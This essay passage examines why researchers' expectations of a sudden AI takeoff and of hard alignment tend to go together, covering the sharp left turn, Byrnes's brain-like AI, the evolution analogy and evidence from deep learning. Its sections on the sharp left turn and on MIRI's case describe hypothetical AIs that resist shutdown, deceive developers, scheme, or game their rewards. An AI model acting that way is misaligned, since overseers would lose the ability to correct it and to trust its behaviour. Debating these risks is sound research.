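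But Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect a jump. He thinks an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could suddenly change its behaviour. He also expects regulation to limit the visible effects of early AI, since even a good self-driving system can't be used on the road without permission, and he thinks an AI might rewrite itself. He warns readers not to treat any one of his scenarios as the linchpin of his worldview. If someone persuaded him that there was no core, he could still expect a sudden takeoff for these other reasons, and he might remain pessimistic too. An observer would then wrongly conclude that the core had never mattered to either belief.

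### The sharp left turn

A core can also make alignment hard, because abilities and goals may carry over differently to new situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects some team to train an AI that at some point starts to work well far outside its training conditions. The AI could then master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and he predicts that the AI's good behaviour won't carry over with its abilities.

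His reason is that good thinking is much the same everywhere. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, and Soares pictures these lessons as a well that systems slide into. Yudkowsky explains the point in terms of feedback, in a passage Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Training corrects an AI's wrong beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits what the AI's makers want in every training case and differs elsewhere, because that goal causes no failures in training. Good thinking serves almost any goal, so getting better at it doesn't bring an AI closer to the intended one.

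Soares imagines a company that trains its AI, across many games and simulations, to let certain characters remove it from the game. The AI complies, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Once the AI starts to generalise, it can work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving whatever goals it has. That reasoning overrides the training that made it accept shutdown, though the training that made its beliefs more accurate still works.

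A compact core of general intelligence therefore supports two separate inferences. If a few principles give broad ability, an AI that acquires them will gain many abilities together, which will look like a jump. And if those principles work with any goal, acquiring them won't help make the AI's goal right, whether it happens quickly or slowly.

Soares's argument still relies partly on speed, since he describes abilities leaping forward and alignment failing "in the same stroke". If the AI took ten years to learn to generalise, its willingness to accept shutdown would presumably weaken over those years, in systems that people could study and that couldn't yet defeat them. A core would still make alignment hard, but researchers could observe some of the failures. So the core seems to add to pessimism partly through the leap and partly without it, as in the mixture described earlier.

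Soares says people misunderstand why he is pessimistic. He regards alignment as a normal scientific problem of the kind humanity has solved before, perhaps somewhat trickier because intelligence is more complicated than, say, physics. He is pessimistic because, in his view, almost nobody is working on the hard parts. That is a judgement about the research field, but he counts those parts as the hard ones because he expects a sharp left turn. Someone who expected no such turn could look at the same field and think it was working on roughly the right problems.

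Other researchers dispute the claim about goals. Beren Millidge argues that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities do. Byrnes attributes part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision future AIs will have. That seems right, because an AI gets feedback on its goals when people watch it closely and correct it often, but not when it spends months working things out alone.

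### Byrnes's version of the core

Byrnes makes the fullest case for the core in two posts from June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* is about takeoff and *Foom & Doom 2* is about alignment, so it is fairly easy to see which premise supports each conclusion.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, repeated across about a hundred million small units. Even if this is wrong, he says, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with that one design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

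Byrnes contrasts three views of how an AI will take on a new job, such as industrial design. Economists expect humans to do the research needed to fit the AI to the job. People who expect language models to become AGI think other AIs will do that research. Byrnes himself thinks nobody will have to do it. He notes that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to learn industrial design can learn it.

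Once an AI based on this algorithm does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He expects this stage to last at most two years, in which time a team of fifteen could supply thirty person-years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs based on language models take over AI research. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022.

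The cortex is decent evidence for a core, but it doesn't support these numbers by itself. It shows that a compact algorithm can produce general intelligence, though researchers might still need decades to get from a poor version to a good one. Byrnes also expects fast progress because of how a brain-like AI would learn. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess from self-play. He thinks anything that could stop such an AI short of superintelligence would also stop it from becoming useful. He also thinks that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could get any missing tricks from a hundred thousand neuroscience papers.

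Byrnes doesn't need AI to improve itself for any of this. He recalls a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement gets steadily harder, but the effort AIs supply grows even faster, so takeoff is quick. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low after the discovery, so that ordinary effort is enough. Two people can agree that takeoff will be sharp even if only one of them believes in a core. A survey about speed alone would put them in the same group.

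Third, if a few cheap chips can train a superintelligence, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and Byrnes thinks regulators would have little hope of stopping them all. This makes him more pessimistic, and the argument depends on the low cost of training, not on how suddenly the AI improves or how hard it is to align.

### Why he expects misalignment

The first of Byrnes's four main reasons in the second post is where an AI's behaviour comes from. A language model mostly does something because a human would do it in a similar situation. He puts this at 99% and gives a partly invented example, in which the model's chance of writing a correct proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before training to 0.1% after it has learned from human text, and to 30% after further training. Counted in powers of ten, imitation provides about 95% of that gain, which is close enough to 99% to support his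 point. The model also picks up human decency by imitating people. A brain-like AI would instead do things because they had led to reward. It could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream without picking up any wish to behave as he does. Byrnes compares this to how a person with no social instincts sees other people, and he thinks it is the default for an AI.

Second, programmers would have to write the reward as code, and the AI would pursue what the code rewarded, even if they had meant something else. He mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Third, a brain-like AI would keep learning as it worked, so its idea of its options could change after its makers had tested it. Finally, he doubts that weaker AIs could supervise it. If it had spent six months planning a company, a supervisor couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most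 of what it had learned, and that learning might change the supervisor's own goals.

Even in a gradual takeoff, where the brain-like AI took twenty years to go from a toddler's level to a genius's, it still wouldn't imitate, its reward would still be a piece of code, and it would still change as it learned. Supervision would also still be a problem, though people would have longer to look for a way round it. Byrnes himself separates his objections to AI supervision from the practical troubles that a fast takeoff would cause. He also says that he isn't held up by having no scheming, slightly subhuman AI to experiment on, although the loss of such systems is one of the main reasons why a jump might make alignment harder.

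The reasons in the second post therefore depend on the new paradigm and hardly at all on the takeoff claim. The first post adds reasons that do depend on takeoff. For instance, he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone puts the new kind of AI to general use, which leaves little chance to test anything. But his case for misalignment would mostly stand without these reasons.

Byrnes's case for expecting misalignment would also mostly stand without a compact core. He expects a sudden takeoff because the algorithm is simple and needs little compute, and misalignment because it learns from reward. These properties are separate, and he links them only because he thinks the brain has both. A simple algorithm could conceivably work by imitation, and a messy technology that develops gradually could come to rely on reward. Byrnes says that people who expect language models to reach superintelligence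 should worry about the second possibility, because getting there would take far more training for results and leave less influence from human text. The shared root in his case is a belief about brain-like AI that includes the core as one part. Someone who accepted only the core would have his reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff but lack most of his reasons for expecting misalignment.

Steven Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, according to the notice for a 2025 interview, Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*. But he thinks technical alignment is less hopeless than Yudkowsky does. He argues that programmers will get to write an AI's basic drives directly, and that even a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about the results. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard alignment is, even though both believe in a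 compact core of general intelligence and expect nearly the same takeoff. Byrnes's stated reasons for the difference don't involve takeoff speed.

### Replies from people who expect smooth scaling

Byrnes reckons that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In a long reply under his first post, one commenter argues that even if Byrnes is right about a new paradigm, takeoff would be slower than he thinks, because researchers will have a weak version of the new algorithm before a good one and will probably combine it with language models. The commenter adds that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

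The commenter also denies that a simple core means a short path. A thirty-page guide could convey the core of how modern language models work, yet getting from that core to current models took many years of research. In chess and Go, AI took years to pass through the range of human ability. By the commenter's estimate, AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human. The commenter expects general AI to gain less from added computing power, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power. A company that already owns 40,000 chips could provide that almost at once if the first human-level system needs only one gaming card, as Byrnes thinks, but nobody could if it needs a giant data centre, as the commenter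 expects. So the two could agree on the rate of improvement and still disagree about whether a sudden jump is likely.

The reply's point about imitation is the most useful one for working out causes. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI learns without imitation. The commenter replies that developers can combine imitation with nearly any method, and would do so because it gives results earlier, which would smooth the takeoff. The commenter is discussing only takeoff, but adding imitation would also affect alignment, because Byrnes thinks an AI's decency comes from imitation. If the commenter persuaded him, he would have reason to expect both a more gradual takeoff and better-behaved AI, and neither expectation would have caused the other.

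Byrnes, who had long been puzzled that so many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less, describes the opposite case. He says he can make sense of their estimates by imagining that Claude, Anthropic's language model, keeps getting smarter while its odd behaviour gets fixed, until it is AGI. Someone who pictures the future this way expects AGI to be the same kind of AI as today's and its abilities to grow gradually, and so finds both a smooth takeoff and a friendly AI easy to believe in.

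### Should a fast takeoff mean easier alignment?

One argument suggests that expecting a sudden takeoff should go with optimism about alignment. It came up in September 2025 in the comments on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), which defends the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had been estimating whether AIs could do alignment work fast enough to keep up with growing capabilities. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out that the estimate treated the returns to capabilities research and to safety research as unrelated. If extra research effort soon stops producing progress in capabilities, it probably stops producing progress in safety too.

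Greenblatt spelled out the reasoning in his answer and mostly agreed with it. Takeoff might be slow because researchers learn little about larger systems from small experiments and theory, and that would hold back alignment research as well. If effort produces results quickly, takeoff is fast and alignment should take less work.

The odds of finishing alignment work in time can depend heavily on how takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are linked. Suppose a slow takeoff leaves four years for the work and a fast one leaves one year, and the work takes two years if alignment is hard and six months if it is easy. Fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, as are hard and easy alignment. If speed and difficulty are unrelated, the work finishes in time 75% of the time, because it runs late only when takeoff is fast and alignment is hard. The work always finishes in time if a fast takeoff always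 comes with easy alignment, but only half the time if a fast takeoff always comes with hard alignment.

Lifland's point can also make success look less likely. If the work takes eight years when alignment is hard and two when it is easy, linking fast takeoff with easy alignment lowers the chance of success from 25% to zero. He thinks the link should make people's estimates more extreme in the direction they already lean.

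Greenblatt raised the exception that there might be a small, simple core of intelligence that people can find largely from first principles, in which case he thinks alignment is harder. (He also mentioned a correlation among people's beliefs, apparently as a second exception, but his wording links hard alignment with slow takeoff, which would support Lifland. He may have meant the reverse.) He didn't explain why a core makes alignment harder, but Byrnes offers a reason in his first post. Once the new kind of AI is good enough to help with alignment, Byrnes expects superintelligence to need only a bit more iteration, while alignment still needs difficult conceptual work. Soares, who also commented on Raemon's post, doubts that anyone can solve alignment by adding up lots of "dumb labor". Both think extra effort advances AI capabilities much more readily than it advances alignment.

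Greenblatt also argued with Rohin Shah, lead author of DeepMind's safety plan, about whether alignment and capabilities research are alike. Greenblatt thinks capabilities researchers get better feedback, partly because an AI that schemes will try to avoid detection. Shah replied that advanced capabilities work will also involve tasks whose results are hard to check, and that much alignment research doesn't require studying real schemers. Lifland's argument is stronger the more alike the two fields are.

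Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect both a sudden takeoff and hard alignment. Belief in a compact core of general intelligence can explain why they hold these views together, but reasoning about how quickly research pays off can't. People who reasoned that way and expected a fast takeoff should often expect alignment to take less work. They might still worry about the lost time, but they wouldn't usually think the problem itself was harder. A survey could test this. Among people who believe in a core, those who expect a faster takeoff should also expect harder alignment, while among everyone else the relationship should be weaker or reversed.

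### A core without the pessimism

Martin, who distinguished a discontinuity from fast but smooth growth, has asked whether someone could believe in a sudden jump to a core of general intelligence and still expect alignment methods like today's to work. He thinks they could, if AIs from before the jump are good enough to help with alignment research before the dangerous kind arrives. This also assumes that the jump doesn't come before those AIs have all the abilities the research needs. Another participant doubted that even this was consistent, but thought that slow action by governments could fit with a jump that was far enough away.

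Byrnes accepts the jump but doesn't think Martin's condition will hold. He is happy for people to use language models in alignment research, but he expects them to remain tools, like search engines or programming software, rather than become researchers. Even great success in mathematics wouldn't prove him wrong. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he distinguishes formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof, from questions like how to program and deploy AGI so that the future goes well. An AI could become very good at mathematics by learning from such checks and still be of little use for the alignment research that Martin's optimist is counting on.

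## The evolution analogy as a shared root

Byrnes's main evidence for a compact core is the human cortex, which evolution produced. Others draw two separate lessons from the history of evolution itself. The first is that AI capabilities may jump, as human capabilities did when fairly small biological changes let humans quickly outstrip chimpanzees. The second concerns AI goals. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, roughly how many descendants they leave, but produced creatures who like ice cream and use contraception, so AI developers may also fail to instil the goals they reward.

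The evolution analogy could be a shared root of both beliefs. Someone who trusts evolution as a guide to AI could come to expect a sudden jump because of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and become pessimistic about alignment because humans use contraception. But the two lessons rest on different facts, so it isn't obvious why a person who accepts one should accept the other.

### From chimpanzees to humans

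The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages split only a few million years ago. Humans have since landed on the moon, while chimpanzees still use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky was already using this comparison in his 2008 debate with Hanson. If a modest change in brain size or design could produce such a large difference in ability, a modest change to an AI, which developers might make in months, could produce a similar one.

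Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so simple changes that would make it much better at technology could go unselected for a very long time. Once such abilities became advantageous, evolution started selecting for them and they improved quickly. Evolution also favors traits for their immediate benefit to individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know even if their group gains a lot. AI developers, however, try to make AI useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, and he thinks human evolution is poor evidence about takeoff either way.

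Rohin Shah defends this reply in the comments on Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) by imagining a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. After years of physics, the physicist learns algebra much faster than a beginner would. The physicist's ability in algebra would jump suddenly, while their ability in physics would improve steadily.

In the post, Ngo doubts that evolution missed an easy improvement. Chimpanzees have decent memories and social skills but lack language, teaching and close imitation. Ngo puts a 45% probability on the explanation that fits Christiano's view, that evolution doesn't select directly for such cultural skills in species below the human level. He puts 40% on the skills not being much use until a species is good at other things, and 15% on their being too complex for such species to acquire.

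The 40% explanation would make a jump in AI more likely, because usefulness would have a threshold. Suppose parents teach a skill to their children, who copy it correctly 90% of the time. The skill then lasts about ten generations on average, compared with twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. A steady improvement in copying produces a steep rise in how much a culture can keep. One commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

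Ngo also doubts that AI developers will do much better than evolution. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared, and it could again overlook something just as important. Computing power would keep growing in the meantime, so a late discovery might produce a bigger jump than an early one. Ngo gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs.

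Shah thinks this misses the point, because Christiano's argument was that "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". On that argument, even rather stupid developers would get smooth progress if they kept choosing the more useful AI. Shah and Ngo then consider an experiment that breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys to progress more smoothly than humans did, and Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. Nobody can run the experiment, so both are relying on a general sense of how minds improve.

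Another critic of Christiano makes a similar appeal to the nature of minds. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that evolution moves only in small steps, so if ability rose suddenly, some small changes to a mind must produce large jumps in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter answers that evolution may not have selected for intelligence until quite recently, and may then have raised it quickly through small changes that each brought an ordinary gain.

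People in this debate disagree about which side some of the facts support. Ngo asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. He counts a "yes" in Christiano's favour, since it would mean that evolution had missed something easy. Shah at first thought a "yes" would support a sudden takeoff, because simple changes might then transform a neural network too. It seems unlikely that many people came to expect a sudden takeoff because of a fact that careful readers can interpret either way.

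Ngo also reported that the exercise moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. One reader multiplied out Ngo's probabilities and concluded that Ngo should be 85% confident that Christiano's reply fails. Ngo answered that by the fourth level of a nested argument, he is no longer confident that he is arguing about the right thing.

### Culture as the explanation

On some accounts, culture explains nearly the whole human leap. People today can get to the moon because knowledge has accumulated over thousands of generations, whereas a person raised alone in a forest couldn't. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that nobody can repeat a leap of this kind, because humanity has already gone from having no physics to theories that explain most of what we see around us, and making those theories more accurate is a smaller step. This is a fair point about understanding, but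 it is less reassuring about power, since an AI could work entirely from today's physics and still design much better weapons.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates the effect of culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. Pope says that in other animals, all that learning is lost when the animal dies. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of it, each generation passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 updates. Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly because culture let them keep some of the learning that had previously been lost.

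Pope doesn't think AI developers have any comparable waste to recover. They already spend most of their computing power on training one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained billions of small ones and discarded each one. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but the new one uses far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering all of that would hardly produce a leap.

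This depends on Pope's account of human history being right, and nobody knows exactly what caused human culture to take off. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, so some learning was passing from one generation to the next long before humans appeared. If our ancestors already had a good way to pass on knowledge and lacked only some particular trick, such as symbolic language, then the human case again looks like a small discovery with huge effects.

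Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen once AIs do more AI research than humans do, or once they actively gather training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) replies that these routes look a lot like culture. AIs that improve the training of later AIs are doing roughly what humans do when they teach their children, and many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. So Pope and his critic both think a fast takeoff is possible, and both could hold that view without the evolution analogy.

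### From fitness to ice cream

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly to argue that developers can't predict an AI's goals from what they trained it to do. Nobody who knew only that natural selection favours fitness would have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. They call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it.

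Pope objects that evolution never trained a human brain directly. It adjusted the genome, which built a brain with its own reward system, and the brain then learned from its own experience. That reward system contains nothing about fitness, and evolution doesn't correct a particular person who starts to want the wrong things. Modern humans also learn their values in the modern world, so Pope describes ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data. Their different behaviour therefore isn't a case of one trained system going wrong somewhere new, although people sometimes compare it to an AI that might carry goals from training into use.

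Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* applies the same reasoning to ice cream. Ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution had no chance to discourage people from wanting it. AI developers can penalise behaviour they dislike as soon as they see it. They can also expose a model to human values directly, whereas evolution could not expose people to the concept of fitness.

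The critic finds this less comforting than Pope does. If what humans want depends heavily on the details of how each new brain learns, what an AI wants may depend just as heavily on the details of its training, and developers change the data and methods for each more capable system. Penalising bad behaviour also helps only when developers can see it and recognise it as bad.

The disagreement most useful for working out causes is about the size of the genome. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that because the genome holds so little information, evolution could shape motives only coarsely. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the network, so they expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. They think a human upbringing is the better comparison, because a child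 who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference but conclude the opposite, that training is even less likely than evolution to produce real kindness. They argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful. Evolution therefore favoured people who really cared about their friends, because this was a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can instil a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can teach an AI to seem friendly in each situation without making it care.

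Both arguments could be partly right. Finer control should bring an AI's behaviour in training closer to what developers reward, as Barnett and colleagues say, while leaving open which motives produce that behaviour, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. The two sides disagree about whether shaping behaviour closely enough also shapes motives. Evolution can't settle that, since both sides accept that it never had such fine control, so the pessimists and the optimists are each relying on an answer they already held.

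### Accepting one lesson without the other

The two lessons are logically independent. If human intelligence had taken 300 million years to develop instead of a few million, people could still have invented contraception. And if humans had wanted as many children as possible, they could still have outstripped chimpanzees just as fast.

Someone who accepts only the lesson about capabilities thinks that a small change in design can produce whole new areas of ability, but also that developers have much better control over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours. They expect a sudden takeoff by an AI that mostly wants what its makers intended. They may still fear it for other reasons, such as the lack of earlier failures that would serve as warnings, but then their pessimism comes from their belief in a sudden takeoff and not directly from the evolution analogy.

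Someone who accepts only the lesson about goals could be a pessimistic gradualist. They might agree with Vinding that the human leap can't happen twice, and so expect AI to improve steadily, but still think that rewarding good behaviour never guarantees good motives, with contraception as a striking example. People can also reach pessimism without this lesson, as Byrnes does. His reasons for expecting misalignment would still hold if natural selection had made humans care only about fitness.

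Someone who believes that a powerful selection process tends to produce important things nobody selected for would naturally accept both lessons. Evolution selected for fitness and produced humans who build rockets and like ice cream. Ngo comes close to saying this in his critique of Christiano. He suspects that developers won't manage to specify the abilities they want, so they will train AIs on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalise. Powerful abilities could then emerge without anyone planning them. He expects this for much the same reasons that he expects trouble with alignment.

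Christiano rejects both lessons, in each case relying on AI developers' ability to choose what to select for and keep selecting for it. He expects usefulness to grow smoothly because developers keep selecting for it. On goals, he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He thinks that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

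So beliefs about how well developers control the results of training could be a shared root. Someone who thinks this control is poor has some reason to expect both surprising abilities and wrong goals, and would find evolution a good illustration of each. Someone who thinks developers have good control would reject the analogy on both points. Either person's opinion of the analogy would reflect their belief about control, rather than being the source of their expectations about AI.

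### Evidence or illustration

A person may accept both lessons because they trust the analogy, or because they had already reached both conclusions and found evolution a good way to explain them. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* suggests a good test in its title. Someone who trusted evolution as a model of AI training would also use it to predict other things about neural networks, such as what they learn first or which mistakes they make. Defenders of the analogy do offer some general similarities, for example that both processes discover solutions that nobody engineered. According to the post, someone who knew nothing about deep learning would do better to think of evolution than of a car or a rock, but a small amount of knowledge about deep learning makes the comparison redundant, and brains are a closer match anyway.

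Another test is whether people become less confident when they learn of a large difference between evolution and training, as they should if their views depend on the analogy. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one speaker admits that natural selection and gradient descent differ but doesn't think the differences matter "to the morals I draw". That is reasonable if the speaker has a separate argument for those morals, but a speaker who had learned them from evolution would need to show why the differences don't matter.

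Pope and his critic disagree about how much we can learn about AI from the evolution analogy. Pope invents a car company whose cars explode because its mad owners used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this, he says, because they would never do the same thing. The critic replies that if a leading carmaker really did this, it would be a valuable warning about whether to trust companies with dangerous products. The critic also argues that a sudden jump and misaligned goals in AI would surely look less likely if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people mostly did try to maximise their fitness, so the actual history must make them look somewhat more likely.

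Pope answers that a fact supports a theory only when the fact would be less likely if the theory were false. Because most of what each generation learned was not passed on during evolution, he thinks a sudden human leap was almost certain whether or not intelligence generally tends to jump. If he is right about the mechanism, the leap provides almost no evidence about AI. A reader who is only 80% sure of the mechanism should still count the leap as some evidence, though probably not enough to persuade a gradualist to expect a jump.

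The critic's worry would remain even if Pope were right on every point about evolution. When Pope argues that present alignment methods already survive changes in how developers build AI, the critic objects that the worry was always about methods breaking down at much higher levels of capability.

Yudkowsky's history also suggests that he drew the lesson about goals, at least in its present form, after he already expected AIs to have alien values. The early argument that Collier describes was about hand-written AIs, so a comparison between natural selection and gradient descent can't have been his original reason. The lesson about capabilities is more likely to have been a cause in his case, because it was one of his arguments for a fast takeoff as early as 2008.

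Some critics object to arguing about AI risk by analogy at all, because people can choose a comparison to suit the conclusion they want. Training can be compared to natural selection, dog breeding or raising a child, and the choice largely determines whether one concludes that the AI will turn out well. Another objection, raised in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, is that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". Yudkowsky and Soares treat the artificial sweetener sucralose as an example of humans escaping evolution's purposes, but the review notes that sucralose helps people avoid obesity, which harms fertility, and so brings them closer to what evolution selected for.

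Not every objection of this kind works. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that humans can't have departed from evolution's goals because evolution has none. One commenter replies that gradient descent has no goals either, yet it still produces networks with particular behaviour. Another would rather drop all the analogies and gather evidence about how AI works.

Avoiding analogies completely is hard, because nobody can yet study an AI far beyond human ability. Barnett and colleagues criticize the book for relying on parables, but they compare AI to Microsoft and to genetically engineered humans when they argue that it will pass through a long middle stage. Pope used an analogy about exploding cars to argue against the evolution analogy. Even forecasting from today's language models requires assuming that later systems will resemble them in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares caution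 against generic biological analogies, such as ranking language models on a scale from insects to mammals, and recommend using narrower ones with care.

Analogies are more reliable for showing that something can happen than for estimating how likely it is. Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce minds that don't want what it selected for, and that a species can pull far ahead of its relatives in a short time. Neither fact gives a probability for AI. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and people who put it at 10% can accept both facts, so most of the difference between their estimates must come from other beliefs.

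## Trust in evidence from deep learning as a shared root

The people at 90% and the people at 10% may differ partly because they disagree about how much we can learn about far more capable neural networks from today's. Through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, researchers have observed a lot about what AIs can do and how they behave. Some researchers apply those observations fairly freely to future systems. Others think the observations will stop applying as AIs become more capable, probably before the point that matters most.

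Trust in evidence from deep learning affects expectations about both takeoff and alignment. Average performance has risen fairly smoothly as developers have added computing power, which is part of the evidence behind DeepMind's safety plan. Current models also mostly do what people ask. People who extrapolate from both facts will expect progress to be gradual and alignment to take work but be manageable, while those who don't extrapolate will find neither fact reassuring.

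Suppose two people each start with a 50% probability that a jump is coming and a 50% probability that alignment is very hard. The first thinks the smooth progress so far is four times as likely without a coming jump as with one, and that cooperative models are four times as likely if alignment is tractable as if it is hard. Both of this person's probabilities fall to 20%. The second thinks today's networks would look the same in every case, so both probabilities stay at 50%. In a population with both kinds of people, those who thought a jump more likely would also be more pessimistic about alignment, although neither belief had influenced the other.

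But distrusting the evidence hasn't made the second person more pessimistic. It leaves their estimate unchanged, so if both people had started at a 10% chance of disaster, the second would still be at 10%. They would need some other reason to become nearly certain of disaster, such as a compact core or a lesson from evolution. So this distrust could explain why good news from AI labs doesn't reassure some people, but not why they were alarmed in the first place.

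### The case for extrapolating

In an online discussion of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one researcher considered what would follow if AGI is close and needs no further breakthroughs. The first AI able to build its own successor would then be much like present models, but somewhat smarter. For things to go well, that AI has to be aligned, and each AI after it has to be able to create and align the next. The researcher thinks developers have more or less met the first condition, or could without too much trouble. Models sometimes lie or flatter, but they mostly try to do what people ask, and it seems very unlikely that GPT-5 is already pretending to be helpful so that it can sabotage alignment research later. Alignment researchers would also already have the right kind of system to experiment on.

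The same researcher leans towards thinking alignment is hard, and thinks the assumption of no further breakthroughs is probably false. If AGI is five breakthroughs away, nobody knows whether it will be anything like Claude. So here a belief about how AI will progress makes someone willing to extrapolate from current models, and that willingness leads to optimism. This is closer to a direct path from takeoff expectations to views on alignment than to a shared root, though a belief about the number of breakthroughs isn't quite a belief about a sudden jump.

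Another argument from the discussion needs fewer assumptions. As AIs become more capable, they may start plotting against people, and any plotting will become more dangerous. There is no strong reason to expect both changes at the same level of capability. If AIs start plotting early, they will do it clumsily, and developers will have a good chance of catching them. If they start late, developers will have had very capable, honest AIs for some time and could have used them for alignment work.

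Some recent experiments support this side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, each assigned one failure to fix, such as deception or sycophancy. The AI searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a smaller model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to raise that model's scores on public safety benchmarks without making it less capable. Across ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the AI hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The AI did better than twenty-eight experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

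This is a small example of both things the optimistic argument needs, AIs doing alignment work and fixes that still work on a larger model. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because a benchmark could score them. They contrast such failures with problems like detecting hidden knowledge in a model, where people could misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its mistakes. A pessimist would say the deadly problems are of this second kind.

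AI companies also extrapolate in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's latest models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, partly on the basis of experience with its earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. This use of past experience only requires evidence to carry over from one generation to the next, which is a much weaker assumption than that it carries over to superintelligence.

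### MIRI's case against extrapolating

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers can train on a model's behaviour but cannot put a particular goal into a network or check that it is there. A model that shares its makers' values and a model that has only learned which answers they like could pass the same ethics test. MIRI expects training to produce something like the second. It considers the changes superficial when a chatbot is made presentable through a long process of correction. Its example is Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, which showed the public behaviour that this process usually hides.

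The other half of the case is that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave a rough way to estimate how many. One of these problems is that an AI might behave well to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that this problem will appear about halfway through the list. If so, around half of the problems will first appear after AIs have begun deceiving researchers, who can then no longer trust good behaviour.

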